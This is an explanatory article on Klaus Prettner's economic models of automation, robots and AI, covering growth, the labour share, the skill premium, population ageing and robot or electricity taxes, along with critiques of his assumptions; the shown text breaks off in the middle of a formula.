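# Klaus Prettner on automation, economic growth and artificial general intelligence

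## Who is Klaus Prettner, and why did an economist of ageing turn to automation?

Klaus Prettner is an Austrian economist who studies what makes economies richer over decades and how ageing populations, robots and artificial intelligence (AI) change that process. He is Professor of Macroeconomics and Digitalization at WU Vienna University of Economics and Business. Most of his papers on automation build on the observation that a robot does a worker's job, but the investor who owns it collects what it earns. Prettner has drawn conclusions from this about wages, inequality and taxes. Since 2025 he has also written with the economist Jakub Growiec about how much risk of human extinction a society should accept for AI-driven growth.

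Prettner took his doctorate in economics at the University of Vienna in 2009 and his habilitation, the qualification for a professorship in the German-speaking countries, at the Vienna University of Technology (TU Wien) in 2014. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists posts in population economics at the Austrian Academy of Sciences between 2008 and 2012, with a year at Harvard in the middle. After working at Göttingen and TU Wien, he became professor of growth and distribution at the University of Hohenheim in Stuttgart in October 2015, and he moved to WU in September 2020. His most frequent co-authors include Michael Kuhn and David Bloom, a Harvard economist and demographer. He writes with both on health and ageing. He has also worked with Holger Strulik on innovation and inequality, with Emanuel Gasteiger on robot taxes, and with Ana Lucia Abeliansky on robots and population.

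In his early papers, Prettner asked whether a society with fewer children can stay prosperous. He wrote one of them, subtitled "Do Education and Health Ride to the Rescue?", with Bloom and Strulik in 2013. He turned to robots partly because they might also help such a society stay prosperous.

### The terms his models use

A production function is a formula that turns inputs into output. Prettner usually starts from a standard one:

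Y = K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is the output of the whole economy and L the number of workers. K is traditional capital, the machines and buildings that workers use but that do not replace them. The number α lies between 0 and 1. Economists often set it near one third, so that a 1 percent rise in K raises output by about a third of a percent. If markets are competitive, each input earns its marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of it. A worker with better machines produces more, so in this formula investment raises wages. The labour share, the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits, stays at 1 − α, or about two thirds, however many machines firms install.

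Automation capital breaks that pattern. The term covers robots, 3D printers and software that do the work of labour but that people own and accumulate like any other capital. Abeliansky and Prettner (2021), in *Population Growth and Automation Density*, call it P and add it to labour:

Y = K^α × (L + P)^(1−α)

The plus sign matters most here because it means one more unit of P does exactly what one more worker does. The owner of that unit therefore receives the same wage a worker would. With K held fixed, adding robots lowers wages and the labour share even as it raises output per worker.

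The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Above 1, two inputs are gross substitutes, meaning that when one becomes cheaper, firms switch to it so heavily that its share of their spending rises. Below 1, they are gross complements, and the cheaper input's share falls. In the formula above, robots and workers are perfect substitutes, with an infinite elasticity. Prettner relaxes this extreme assumption in other versions, most often by letting robots replace only low-skilled workers perfectly. The main result of interest is then the skill premium, the wage of high-skilled workers relative to that of low-skilled workers.

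### Why fewer workers could mean more robots

Newspapers warn both that robots will take people's jobs and that there will soon be too few workers. In *Automation and ageing* (2023), a handbook chapter, Abeliansky and Prettner point out that the two could hardly happen at once, and suggest that the shortage of workers may itself be a reason for automation. This is persuasive for an economy as a whole but less so for particular people, since a hospital can lack nurses while many welders in the same town are out of work.

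*Automation and population growth* (Abeliansky and Prettner, 2023) contains the full argument. It began in 2017 as a working paper called "Automation and demographic change". The 2021 version sets out the model. Time runs in generations of about 20 years. Households save a fixed share s of their income and can invest it in traditional capital or in robots. They hold both only if the returns are equal. The return on a robot is the wage, which is high where workers are scarce relative to machines, while the return on traditional capital is higher where workers are plentiful. Investors therefore buy robots until the two returns are equal, which happens when traditional capital K equals α/(1 − α) × (L + P), where L is the number of workers and P the number of robots. With α at one third, that is half a unit of traditional capital for every worker or robot.

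Putting this condition together with the saving rule gives the number of robots per head in the next generation:

p(next) = s(1 − α)(α/(1 − α))^α × (1 + p)/(1 + n) − α

Here p is robots per head now and n is population growth over the generation. Since n appears only in the denominator, faster population growth always means fewer robots per head. The intuition is that savings go where they earn most. In Mali or Niger, to use the paper's examples, labour is abundant and cheap, so a robot would be a poor investment. In Germany, Italy, Japan or South Korea, workers are scarce and expensive, so a robot is worth buying.

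A sceptic will say that this is arithmetic: divide the robots among more people and there are fewer for each. Abeliansky and Prettner reply that population growth thins out robots more than it thins out traditional capital. The equal-returns condition explains why. Traditional capital per head has to stay in proportion to 1 + p, where the 1 is the worker. If capital per head drops by a tenth, 1 + p must drop by a tenth as well, and the whole of that drop falls on p because the worker is still there. (The working paper gives the ratio of the two effects as α(1 − α). Its own condition implies α/(1 − α), but for any α below one half the conclusion survives.)

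They also check a version with two skill levels in which robots replace only low-skilled workers. This version has no neat solution, so they work through it with numbers. An economy that starts with one unit of automation capital per worker has 1.496 units per worker a generation later if its population grows by 0.9 percent a year, and 1.464, about 2 percent less, if it grows by 1 percent.

The baseline model sets the labour force equal to the population, so it has no pensioners. It therefore covers only slow or negative population growth, which is just part of what people mean by ageing. A second version includes retirement, and faster population growth lowers robot density in that version too.

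### The test on 60 countries

Abeliansky and Prettner used data from the International Federation of Robotics on yearly deliveries of industrial robots. They estimated each country's robot stock from these deliveries, assuming that a tenth of the stock wears out every year, and divided it by population to get robot density. The sample covers 60 countries from 1993 to 2013, counting the United States, Canada and Mexico as one because they reported jointly until 2011. They averaged the data over three-year periods to smooth out business cycles, which left 300 observations. They then tested whether population growth in one period predicts the growth of robot density in the next, controlling for the investment rate and for shocks common to all countries.

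The answer depends a good deal on the method:

| Method | Coefficient on population growth | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled regression | −0.54 | 0.33 |
| Random effects | −0.69 | 0.35 |
| Fixed effects | −2.03 | 0.89 |
| Corrected fixed effects, three variants | −1.69 to −1.83 | 0.56 to 0.60 |
| System GMM | −3.52 | 1.21 |

A pooled regression ignores which country an observation comes from, and its estimate of the link is too weak to distinguish from chance. Fixed effects compare each country with itself over time, which removes the influence of lasting traits such as an old engineering industry. The corrected variants also allow for the effect of past robot adoption on current adoption. System GMM uses a variable's own past values to deal with influences running in both directions, but Abeliansky and Prettner trust it less than the corrected estimates because the data cover so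 few periods.

Their main result is the fixed-effects estimate, in which 1 percent higher population growth goes with about 2 percent lower growth in robot density. The standard error implies a 95 percent range of roughly −3.8 to −0.3 for the coefficient. Because some growth rates are zero or negative, they add a constant to the rates before taking logarithms. The coefficient therefore relates proportional changes in these shifted rates, and does not mean that one percentage point less population growth goes with two points more robot growth.

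The theory also led them to expect a coefficient below −1, meaning a larger effect than division by more people would produce alone. The fixed-effects range includes −1, and only the GMM estimate in the table is clearly below it, so the evidence for the sign of the effect is much better than the evidence for its size.

The sign stays the same when the authors control for income, trade openness and schooling, when they use labour force growth instead of population growth, and when they drop the heaviest robot users (Germany, South Korea, Japan, China and the North American group).

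### Does slow population growth cause automation?

Publicity for the study made stronger causal claims than the study did. BlueSky Education titled its press release *A drop in population growth causes an increase in investment in robots*, and WU Vienna's *The labor market of the future* calls demographic change "a key driver" of automation. The abstract of the 2023 article rightly uses only the weaker terms "relationship" and "associated with".

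The design excludes some rival explanations. Robots bought in 2010 cannot have lowered the birth rate in 2007, and a permanent trait of Japan cannot explain a change within Japan. But the design cannot exclude other factors that change within a country at about the same time as its population growth. Schooling is an obvious candidate. Parents with fewer children tend to spend more on educating each one, and well-educated workers may be quicker to adopt robots but are also harder for robots to replace. Controlling for secondary-school enrolment accounts for this only crudely. Migration is another problem because it counts towards population growth and responds to the state of the economy. The regressions also omit wages, so they do not test whether scarce labour leads to robot adoption by making labour more expensive.

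Acemoglu and Restrepo offer some support in *Demographics and Automation*. They find that countries that age faster have more robots, and that American local labour markets that age faster have more robot-related activity. They propose a different mechanism, in which ageing creates a shortage of middle-aged workers, who do much of the manual work in factories. Two teams using different measures of demography found a relationship in the same direction, which makes coincidence less likely but doesn't show which mechanism is at work.

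### The book with David Bloom

*Automation and Its Macroeconomic Consequences* (Prettner and Bloom, June 2020), a textbook for advanced students and researchers, devotes a chapter to the demographic argument. Other chapters cover the basic facts, the empirical studies, a simple growth model with automation, an extension in which households choose how much to save, and policy. The last chapter is speculative and ranges from driverless cars to brain stimulation.

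*Automation and Its Macroeconomic Consequences* opens by asking why two centuries of machines replacing workers did not leave everyone unemployed. Part of the answer is that demand grew as machines made workers more productive. The power loom made a weaver a little more than three times as productive, but if cheaper cloth and higher incomes then raised demand for textiles fivefold, the industry would need more weavers than before. Also, as people grew richer, they wanted services more than extra food, and workers moved into services. Prettner and Bloom accept this history but doubt that it is a guide to the future, because rising demand creates jobs for weavers only as long as looms need them. They define automation as the complete substitution of capital for labour, and under that definition demand for textiles can rise fivefold without creating any jobs in weaving.

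Much depends on the definition. Many real machines take over part of a job and leave the rest to a person, and the loom is still a fair comparison for those. The authors say that predictions in this field are sensitive to modelling assumptions, which is why the book presents data alongside the theory.

Its main conclusions are in Bloom and Prettner (2020), *The macroeconomic effects of automation and the role of COVID-19*, a short article from the same month. They are that automation raises productivity and average income, hurts the pay and employment of low-skilled workers, and lowers the labour share.

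### More output, but for whom?

Prettner hopes that robots can offset the effects of ageing on output. In his model with Abeliansky, a country whose population growth slows acquires more robots per head, and because output per head rises in step with 1 + p, it also produces more per head. Abeliansky and Prettner conclude that automation "might help" countries overcome the drag of demographic decline.

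Newer work suggests that automation often fails to offset the effect of ageing on income per head. In *How demography shapes the macroeconomic returns to automation*, Kuncz, Németh and Szabó-Bakos (2026) simulate South Korea, Australia, Italy, Hungary and Türkiye with a model that includes children and pensioners. In their simulations, ageing leads to more use of robots, as Prettner would expect, but income per head declines except in countries that start from low consumption and rely on low-skilled labour.

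In the same equations, once investors hold both robots and machines, the equal-returns condition fixes the wage at a level that does not depend on population growth. If labour becomes scarce, investors add robots until the wage returns to its earlier level. The additional output per head that comes with slower population growth therefore goes entirely to the owners of robots and machines. Retired people who own shares benefit, but those whose pensions are funded by a tax on wages may not, even when the economy is doing well.

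In *The challenge is to ensure that broad segments of society benefit*, an interview published by the University of Economics in Bratislava, Prettner says automation can ease some of the economic problems of ageing and shrinking workforces. He opposes slowing it down, but calls for tax systems that still work when labour's share of income declines. In the book's last chapter, *Peering into the future* (2020), he and Bloom imagine robots that help old people to wash, cook and take their medicine at home. They also warn that parts of the population may end up cut off from economic development altogether.

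## What happens to growth and wages when machines can replace workers?

In the standard theory of growth, which goes back to Robert Solow's work in 1956, investment alone cannot keep making a country richer. Suppose α is one third, so output per worker is the cube root of machines per worker. Doubling the machines then raises output by only 26 percent, but it doubles the number that wear out each year. If people save 20 percent of their income and 5 percent of the machines wear out each year, the stock stops growing at 8 units per worker. All saving then goes to replacing worn-out machines, output per worker stays at 2, and only better technology can raise it.

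Prettner's *A Note on the Implications of Automation for Economic Growth* (2017, in print 2019) shows that growth can continue without better technology if some machines replace workers. Output is again Y = K^α × (L + P)^(1−α), with traditional capital K, workers L and automation capital P (robots). In Solow's model, the return on investment falls because the number of machines grows while the number of workers does not. With robots, savers can add to both terms of the formula. Once robots greatly outnumber workers, doubling K and P doubles output, so the return no longer falls. Economists call this an AK model because output is a constant, A, times capital.

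In an earlier version of this idea, *Robotics and Growth*, Steigum (2011) assumed that robots easily replace workers and found that the economy either levels off or grows forever. If it grows forever, a subsidy for saving permanently raises the growth rate.

Prettner follows Solow in assuming that households save a fixed share s of all their income. He adds a second share, here called m, for the part of that saving that goes into robots. If δ is depreciation and n is population growth, output per head in the long run grows at the rate

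g = s × m^(1−α) × (1 − m)^α − δ − n

If this is zero or negative, growth stops, as it does in Solow's model. With the numbers above and a constant population, an economy that puts a tenth of its saving into robots stops growing, while one that puts in half grows by 5 percent a year. Growth is fastest, at about 5.6 percent, when the share is 1 − α, or two thirds. A higher share slows growth because robots also need buildings and equipment to work with.

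The formula also shows why faster population growth lowers growth per head. In Solow's model, faster population growth lowers income per head but doesn't change its long-run growth rate. In Prettner's model, capital drives long-run growth, and each additional person leaves less capital per head. This effect is in addition to the link between population growth and robot adoption. Prettner considers the prediction consistent with the evidence. Many models of growth through research predict the opposite because more people means more researchers, but his model leaves research out.

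### A worked example with equal returns

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates for any country. They keep α at one third, saving at 20 percent and depreciation at 5 percent, with a constant population. The example differs from Prettner's article in one respect, which is that savers choose how to split their saving between the two kinds of capital, so both earn the same return. Prettner fixes that split in advance.

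Equal returns require half a unit of traditional capital for every worker or robot. Putting that into the production function gives

Y = 0.53 × (K + P + L)

so a worker, a robot and a unit of traditional capital each earn about 0.53 a year.

| Traditional capital per worker | Robots per worker | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share | Yearly growth of total capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 67% | 27% |
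| 1 | 1 | 1.59 | 0.53 | 33% | 11% |
| 3 | 5 | 4.76 | 0.53 | 11% | 6.9% |
| 10 | 19 | 15.87 | 0.53 | 3% | 5.9% |

As robots multiply, output per unit of total capital approaches 0.53. A fifth of output is saved, which adds 10.6 percent to the capital stock each year. Depreciation removes 5 percent, so growth settles at about 5.6 percent a year. The wage stays constant because investors respond to any increase by buying more robots. All of the growth goes to owners of capital, and the labour share of income falls towards zero.

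A constant wage can still be much lower than the wage before robots arrived. The economy without robots that opened this section had 8 units of machines per worker, output per worker of 2 and a wage of 1.33. If the machines' owners could turn them into robots at no cost, they would convert 5 of the 8 units and keep 3. Output per worker would rise to 4.76, and the wage would fall by 60 percent, to 0.53.

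The example depends heavily on robots being cheap. One robot costs one unit of output, which is less than two years' wages for the worker it replaces. With these saving and depreciation rates, growth continues only if a robot costs less than four years' wages. The example also depends on robots being perfect substitutes for workers. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 2 instead of infinite, and the economy still grows for ever, wages eventually rise at half the rate of output per worker, although the labour share still shrinks towards zero.

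### How much of the fall in the US labour share is due to automation?

In Prettner's formula the labour share equals (1 − α) × L/(L + P), so it falls in proportion to the share of work robots take over. Prettner attributes around 14 percent of the decline in the US labour share over recent decades to automation. He calculates this from the model, so the figure depends on how many robots the model produces, which need not be many. If, for illustration, the labour share had fallen by six points from two thirds, 14 percent of the fall would be 0.84 points, and robots doing 1.3 percent of all work would account for it.

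The estimate changed a good deal before publication. *The implications of automation for economic growth and the labor share* (Prettner, 2016), the working paper behind the article, reported that the modelled decline fit the observed one.

Heer and Irmen (2019) reply directly to Prettner in *Automation, Economic Growth, and the Labor Share*, arguing that a flaw invalidates his main results. Savers can invest in either robots or machines, so both must earn the same return. When Heer and Irmen impose this condition, the model "dramatically overestimates" the decline in the US labour share over 50 years. The worked example shows how this can happen, because the labour share falls from 67 percent to 11 percent when savers choose freely between the two assets.

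The objection is right about the theory. Prettner gets a modest decline because his savers put little into robots even when robots would earn a higher return. One could defend the fixed split as a stand-in for technical limits, since for most of those decades no robot could do most jobs at any price, but then the 14 percent estimate reflects limits that the model takes as given. The objection weakens the growth result less. With equal returns the economy can still grow for ever, and the split savers choose approaches the one that maximises growth in Prettner's version.

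Returns on factories and robots can also differ for a while, because factories can't quickly be converted into robots. In *The implications of automation for economic growth when investment decisions are irreversible*, Klarl and Antony (2019) assume that either kind of capital can shrink only through wear. The growth rate then varies while the two kinds are out of balance, but growth still continues indefinitely.

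Other researchers find a larger role for automation than Prettner does. Eden and Gaggl (2019) separate information and communications technology from other capital and attribute more than a quarter of the global decline in the labour share to automation. *The Decline of the Labor Share*, a study of US time series in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*, compares automation with three other explanations: higher markups by firms, weaker bargaining power of workers and faster technical progress in investment goods. It finds that automation is the main driver, though markups matter a lot in the last 20 years of the data. Heer, Süssmuth and Irmen, in *Explaining the Decline in the US Labor Share*, reproduce the division of US income from 1965 to 2015 with a model in which automation capital again replaces workers perfectly. In their simulations, the labour share would have fallen significantly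 less if taxes on labour and capital income had stayed at 1960s rates. These studies define automation differently and cover different places, so their percentages are not directly comparable, but Prettner's 14 percent is at the low end.

Employee pay and benefits now make up roughly half of US gross domestic income. *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions* (2025), which Prettner wrote with Antonio Minniti and Francesco Venturini, examines AI and workers' share of income in Europe.

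### When people save only out of wages

The analysis so far has assumed that households save out of all their income, including income from their robots. Gasteiger and Prettner (2020), in *Automation, Stagnation, and the Implications of a Robot Tax*, change that assumption but keep the production function. Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff had already argued that automation could lower wages, investment and even the welfare of later generations. Gasteiger and Prettner wanted to know why models with such results end in stagnation when Prettner's own model allows perpetual growth.

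The model has overlapping generations. Adults work, save part of their wage and use the savings to buy machines or robots. When they retire, they live on the proceeds and leave no inheritance. With a discount rate of 2 percent a year and a generation of 25 years, adults save 37.5 percent of their wage, whatever the interest rate.

Once savers hold both kinds of capital, equal returns again fix the wage. Each generation of workers therefore saves the same amount per head, and the next generation starts with no more capital per worker than the last. The income from robots, however large, goes to retired people, who spend it. Automation, in the authors' phrase, is "digging its own grave". If workers' productivity grows for some other reason, incomes grow at the same rate, but automation adds nothing to that growth in the long run.

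Gasteiger and Prettner find that the result also holds when people work for two periods, and so have some asset income to save in the second, and in a simulation where robots and workers are imperfect substitutes. A master's thesis by Clemens Lankisch extends the result to two skill levels.

Bequests would give heirs capital income to save from the start, but the model economy still stagnates unless parents care more about their children's welfare than about their own. This part of the argument is weaker than the rest because it depends on the choice of units. The production function has no term for general productivity, and one period now lasts a generation. With α at one third, a unit of capital earns 0.53 over 25 years and is then worn out, so investors get back about half of what they put in and families have little reason to build up wealth. If robots instead earned more than the 2 percent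 a year at which people discount the future, the same equation would give growth even for parents who value their children's welfare only as much as their own. Stagnation without bequests doesn't depend on the choice of units.

### What a robot tax does in this economy

Since low wages hold back investment, a government might tax robots and give the money to workers, who would save some of it. Gasteiger and Prettner examine such a tax in the version of their model where robots and workers are imperfect substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 2. Firms pay the tax on the robots they use, and every working-age adult receives an equal share of the revenue.

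The tax makes robots more expensive relative to traditional capital, so investment shifts towards the machines that workers use. Wages rise, workers save more, and the next generation inherits a larger capital stock. At high rates, the tax lowers the return on both kinds of capital so much that people accumulate less capital and output falls again. Welfare is highest at a tax rate of 55 percent. The best rate is 57 percent if robots are somewhat worse substitutes for workers, and 54 percent if they are somewhat better.

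The gains are tiny. Output per worker varies by less than 0.2 percent across tax rates from zero to 400 percent, and the best rate improves welfare by the equivalent of a few hundredths of a percent of output. This is because robots make up only about a third of a percent of the simulated economy's capital, so the results provide little evidence about the effects of a tax in a heavily automated economy.

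The robot tax does not restart growth. For the economy to keep growing, workers would need an income that rises along with the capital stock, but at a tax rate of 50 percent, the revenue they receive equals only about 0.04 percent of their wages. The shift towards traditional capital raises wages only once, and the economy then settles at a slightly higher level. This result comes from a simulation with one main set of parameters, so it does not prove that a robot tax could never sustain growth.

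Capital in the model cannot move abroad. In practice, firms could put their robots in a country without the tax and export the goods back, so the results apply at best to a large group of countries acting together, such as the whole OECD. The model also leaves out the effect of a robot tax on innovation, which Prettner studies in other work.

### Who does the saving?

Gasteiger and Prettner present their result as a warning that an assumption about saving can determine the outcome in a model of automation, even if it is harmless in most growth models. They do not claim that stagnation is likely or that the overlapping generations model is more realistic, and they call the choice of model an empirical question.

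Neither assumption describes real households well. Most people do save for retirement out of their wages, and many have little other income. But firms reinvest part of their profits instead of paying it out to households, and very rich families seldom spend everything before they die. The assumption that all saving comes from wages therefore seems to be the worse description of how a modern economy funds investment. Solow's assumption is unrealistic in a different way, because it gives a cleaner and a shareholder the same saving rate. Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018), in *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, take a middle course by assuming that only capitalists and skilled workers save. They find that automation is good for growth and bad for equality across a range of model variants.

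If owners of capital do much of the saving, continued growth is more plausible than stagnation. But with perfect substitution and equal returns, wages stay fixed in both models, which differ only in whether the owners get richer.

### Growth with no workers at all

If people could no longer compete with machines in any job, a society that saved only out of wages would have nothing to invest. In *Robotic versus traditional capital complementarity and economic growth*, Bucci, Prettner and Saadaoui (2025) study an economy where people can no longer compete and all output is made with traditional capital and "robotic capital", their term for industrial robots and AI. The owners of this capital have to decide how to divide investment between the two types.

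Once machines can replace workers, growth depends partly on how well robots and traditional capital, such as factories, can substitute for each other. The 2017 article fixes the elasticity of substitution between traditional capital and the work of people and robots at 1. Bucci and colleagues instead use a CES function, a formula in which the elasticity can take any constant value. If the two kinds of capital are poor substitutes, a shortage of one limits what the other can produce, for example when robots have no factory to work in or a factory without workers has no robots. That need not stop growth, because the owners can build more of both, and with constant returns to scale doubling both doubles output.

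Bucci and colleagues work out the range of long-run growth rates such an economy can reach and conclude that full automation can be consistent with what techno-optimists expect. The outcome depends on people's preferences, on how fast capital wears out, and on how easily one kind of capital replaces the other, both in production and in investment. This conclusion assumes that people or robots can make more of both inputs. If production also needed land, energy or minerals in limited supply, and nothing could easily replace them, the falling returns of Solow's model would come back.

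## Who gains and who loses, and what should governments do?

In Prettner's basic growth models, all workers are alike, so robots hurt only people who own none. But real workers differ, and in the United States, less-educated workers' pay fell relative to graduates' in the 1980s and 1990s and has hardly recovered since. *How can robots affect wage inequality?* (Lankisch, Prettner and Fürnkranz-Prskawetz, 2019) explains part of this gap with a model in which robots replace low-skilled workers but not high-skilled ones.

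### Robots widen the wage gap

The production function in this model adds robots, P, to low-skilled workers, Lu, and keeps high-skilled workers, Ls, separate:

Y = K^α × [(1 − β) × Ls^γ + β × (P + Lu)^γ]^((1−α)/γ)

Here β is the weight of low-skilled work in production, and γ determines how easily one kind of work can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution between them is 1/(1 − γ). If each group earns its marginal product, the skill premium is

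((1 − β)/β) × ((P + Lu)/Ls)^(1−γ)

More robots therefore raise the premium unless the two kinds of workers are perfect substitutes. With an elasticity of substitution of 1.5, γ is one third. If robots come to do as much work as all low-skilled workers together, P + Lu doubles and the premium rises by 59 percent.

With traditional capital held fixed, low-skilled wages fall in absolute terms as well. High-skilled wages rise as long as the elasticity is below 1/α, which is 3 when α is one third. Above that threshold, robots indirectly replace high-skilled work so well that everyone's wages fall.

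Meanwhile, output per head rises. Lankisch and colleagues consider rising output, falling low-skilled wages and a rising premium consistent with US data since the 1970s, and conclude that governments should invest in higher education. This match is only weak evidence for their explanation, because trade, weaker unions and a falling minimum wage could produce a similar pattern. Bloom, Prettner and colleagues (2024), in *How will artificial intelligence affect the skill premium*, list these rival explanations but judge the evidence for technology strongest.

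### Why AI might narrow it

Industrial robots weld and assemble, while AI writes code, drafts reports and helps to diagnose diseases. *Artificial intelligence and the skill premium* (Bloom, Prettner and colleagues, 2023; published in *Finance Research Letters* in 2025) therefore adds AI as a third kind of capital, which replaces high-skilled workers. In the model, low-skilled workers and robots carry out one set of tasks, and high-skilled workers and AI carry out another. Firms combine the two sets with traditional capital to produce output.

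AI lowers the skill premium if and only if it can replace high-skilled workers more easily than high-skill tasks can replace low-skill tasks. The condition is γ < φ, where 1/(1 − γ) is the elasticity of substitution between the two sets of tasks and 1/(1 − φ) is the elasticity of substitution between AI and high-skilled workers. AI takes work from high-skilled workers directly. It also takes some from low-skilled workers, because firms shift towards the high-skill tasks that AI has made cheaper. The premium falls if the direct effect is stronger and stays the same if the elasticities are equal.

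Bloom and colleagues simulate an economy resembling the United States in 2019, with 58.4 million workers who have a degree, 98.3 million who do not, and robots worth $17.3 billion. They set the elasticity of substitution between AI and high-skilled workers at 2 and between the two sets of tasks at 1.5.

| Value of AI capital | Skill premium |
|---|---|
| None | 2.00 |
| Half the value of robots | 1.70 |
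| Equal to the value of robots | 1.62 |
| Twice the value of robots | 1.52 |

In the last row, the formula puts high-skilled wages about 15 percent lower than without AI and low-skilled wages about 12 percent higher.

The direction of this result depends on a number that Bloom and colleagues chose rather than estimated. They set the elasticity of substitution between AI and high-skilled workers at 2. At 1.5, AI would leave the premium unchanged, and below that, AI would raise it. The simulation also uses small amounts of AI. Putting $1 trillion of AI capital into the same formula gives a premium of about 1, meaning a degree would bring almost no extra pay. This is a reason to treat the simulation as an illustration rather than a forecast.

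Bloom and colleagues point out that more robots would offset some of AI's effect. With their numbers, robots could offset all of it. If AI grew from nothing to $17.3 billion while the stock of robots doubled, the premium would rise slightly, from 2.00 to about 2.08. The "cautiously optimistic outlook" in the 2024 brief therefore depends on AI spreading quickly relative to robots.

### What wage data reveal about the condition

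Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that economists do not yet have reliable estimates of these elasticities for whole economies. Wage data offer indirect evidence. *High-skilled Human Workers in Non-Routine Jobs are Susceptible to AI Automation* (2024) relates workers' wage growth to how susceptible their occupations are to AI, across four levels of required skill. Wages grew faster in the more susceptible occupations, and the gain was no larger in jobs requiring higher skills.

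This finding counts against the view that AI mainly rewards the highly skilled, but it doesn't show the fall in the premium seen in the simulation. Gains of similar size at every skill level leave the premium roughly unchanged, as one would expect if γ and φ were close in value. The finding compares occupations, though, whereas the condition concerns the whole economy, and research from early 2024 could cover little of AI's spread since ChatGPT.

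In the 2024 brief, Bloom and colleagues suggest that AI may help explain why the US premium grew more slowly in the 2000s and 2010s. This is doubtful because systems that could write and program well enough to compete with many graduates became widely available only at the end of 2022. The simulation also reproduces the premium of the 2000s without any AI.

### The race between machines and education

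The discussion so far has assumed a fixed number of graduates, but a higher wage premium gives people a reason to study. Prettner and Holger Strulik included this choice in a model. They described a basic version in 2017 and published the final version, *Innovation, Automation, and Inequality*, in the *Journal of Monetary Economics* in 2020.

*The Lost Race Against the Machine* (Prettner and Strulik, 2017) models an economy in which high-skilled workers can be managers and engineers in production, or scientists who invent machines. The machines replace low-skilled workers and make managers and engineers more productive. In comparable models by other economists, research first creates new tasks for people, and firms automate those tasks later. Prettner and Strulik call their view of research "less benign" because research directly produces the machines that replace workers.

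Young people then decide whether to get a degree by comparing the extra lifetime income with the effort of studying, which is greater for those with less ability. As new machines push up the skill premium, people of lower ability find a degree worth the effort, and the share of graduates grows. That share cannot reach 100 percent, because some people would need more time to earn a degree than they have, and they remain in the jobs that machines can do.

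Wage inequality leads to wealth inequality because graduates and other workers save the same fraction of their pay for retirement. If graduates earn three times as much, they also accumulate three times as much wealth. The labour share falls as machines take over more of the work. In a later extension, where workers care about whether their pay is fair, automation can leave low-skilled people unemployed against their will.

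Prettner and Strulik conclude that faster growth brings more inequality, whereas the economist Thomas Piketty had argued that growth reduces it. But inequality also rises when they simulate an economy in which productivity growth gradually declines, because even slow research keeps adding machines.

The model excludes AI that does high-skilled work. Prettner and Strulik wrote in 2017 that including it would not change their main results, which was reasonable given the technology of the time but is harder to defend now. If AI lowers the skill premium, as it does in the simulation with Bloom, fewer people have a reason to study, and the process that drives the model runs in reverse.

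### Why taxing the winners may not help the losers

A government could tax graduates and give the proceeds to people without a degree. Prettner and Strulik (2019), in *Innovation, Automation, and Inequality*, find that this often fails to raise the incomes of the low-skilled. The transfer makes studying less worthwhile, so fewer people study. More people then compete for low-skilled jobs, and they have fewer managers and engineers to work with. There are also fewer scientists, so the economy and the tax revenue that funds the transfer grow more slowly.

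Paying for the transfer with a robot tax instead of a progressive wage tax still reduces the reward for studying, but indirectly. Firms buy fewer machines, so inventing them becomes less profitable and demand for scientists and engineers drops.

Redistribution clearly benefits the poor only when the share of people in higher education no longer changes. That could happen late in the process, when nearly everyone able to complete a degree already does. Education subsidies can also achieve less than hoped, and may even reduce the number of students, depending on how the government funds them. For example, if graduates pay for the subsidy through higher taxes, a degree costs less but also adds less to their after-tax income.

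How much this matters depends on how strongly pay affects the choice to study. If family background and the quality of schools matter more, a transfer will discourage few students. Most people who have worked for decades will not return to university under any tax system. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2020) fits this reasoning. In its model of the US economy, it is best to tax robots only until today's routine workers, who can no longer change occupation, retire. In the main scenario of *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026), the best robot tax is zero. The positive rate that Gasteiger and Prettner calculated brought only a tiny gain.

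Prettner presented the work with Strulik to a policy audience at the Austrian Institute of Economic Research (WIFO) in Vienna in July 2019. WIFO reported mixed results for robot taxes, progressive wage taxes and education subsidies. Prettner still supports other forms of redistribution.

### What he has said about jobs and education

Prettner gives the most detailed account of his policy views in a German-language survey, *Automatisierung, Wachstum und Ungleichheit* ("Automation, growth and inequality"), written with Geiger and Schwarzer (2018). The survey found no convincing evidence that automation had reduced total employment. In Germany, output per hour grew almost ninefold between 1950 and 2016, and the number of people in work rose by more than 40 percent, while annual hours per worker fell from 2,400 to about 1,350. The survey cites research linking robots to the loss of about 250,000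 German manufacturing jobs between 1994 and 2014, which new jobs in services offset.

It also repeats an estimate by Prettner, Bloom and a third author that industrial robots would directly replace about 60 million workers worldwide by 2030. That is less than 2 percent of the world's workforce, and the estimate does not count new jobs.

Geiger and colleagues argue that what matters is who owns the robots, and that even large job losses would not necessarily be the most urgent problem. If everyone owned a robot that went to the factory in their place, people could spend the day at leisure.

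They recommend training young people for work that machines do badly or that machines make more productive, such as science, computing, teaching and care for the elderly. They also want money for retraining and lifelong learning. But they warn that some people who lose their jobs cannot retrain, and that education does little about the concentration of wealth.

In 2019, Prettner's advice was to invest in higher education because a degree protected people from robots. In *Could AI Level the Playing Field of Earnings Inequality?*, a later post for the International Federation of Robotics, he and his co-authors shift the emphasis to education and retraining that enable as many people as possible to work with AI. They also call for sensible rules for its use. The shift makes sense if AI competes with graduates, but advice to "work with AI" is much vaguer than advice to get a degree.

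### Taxing electricity instead of robots

Prettner has doubted the case for a robot tax since at least 2018. According to the German survey, such a tax would slow growth and, because capital is mobile, would work only if adopted worldwide. In the column *Fostering a sustainable digital transformation*, Abeliansky, Bloom and colleagues (2023), including Prettner, add that it is hard to define what to tax, since robots on an assembly line can be counted but it is unclear how to count an algorithm that writes advertisements. These researchers propose a higher tax on the carbon emissions that automation causes, with the proceeds going to education and retraining.

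*Electricity Use of Automation or How to Tax Robots?* (Gasteiger, Kuhn and colleagues, 2025), which Prettner co-wrote, examines a related policy, an electricity tax. Robots and data centres need electricity, which governments already meter and tax. The model keeps Prettner's usual production function, but both robots and traditional capital need power, and savers compare returns after electricity costs. If a dollar's worth of robots uses more power than a dollar's worth of other equipment, an electricity tax lowers the return on robots more. Savers then shift towards traditional capital, as they would under a robot tax.

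The exact condition is

electricity per unit of automation capital ÷ electricity per unit of traditional capital > 1 + t

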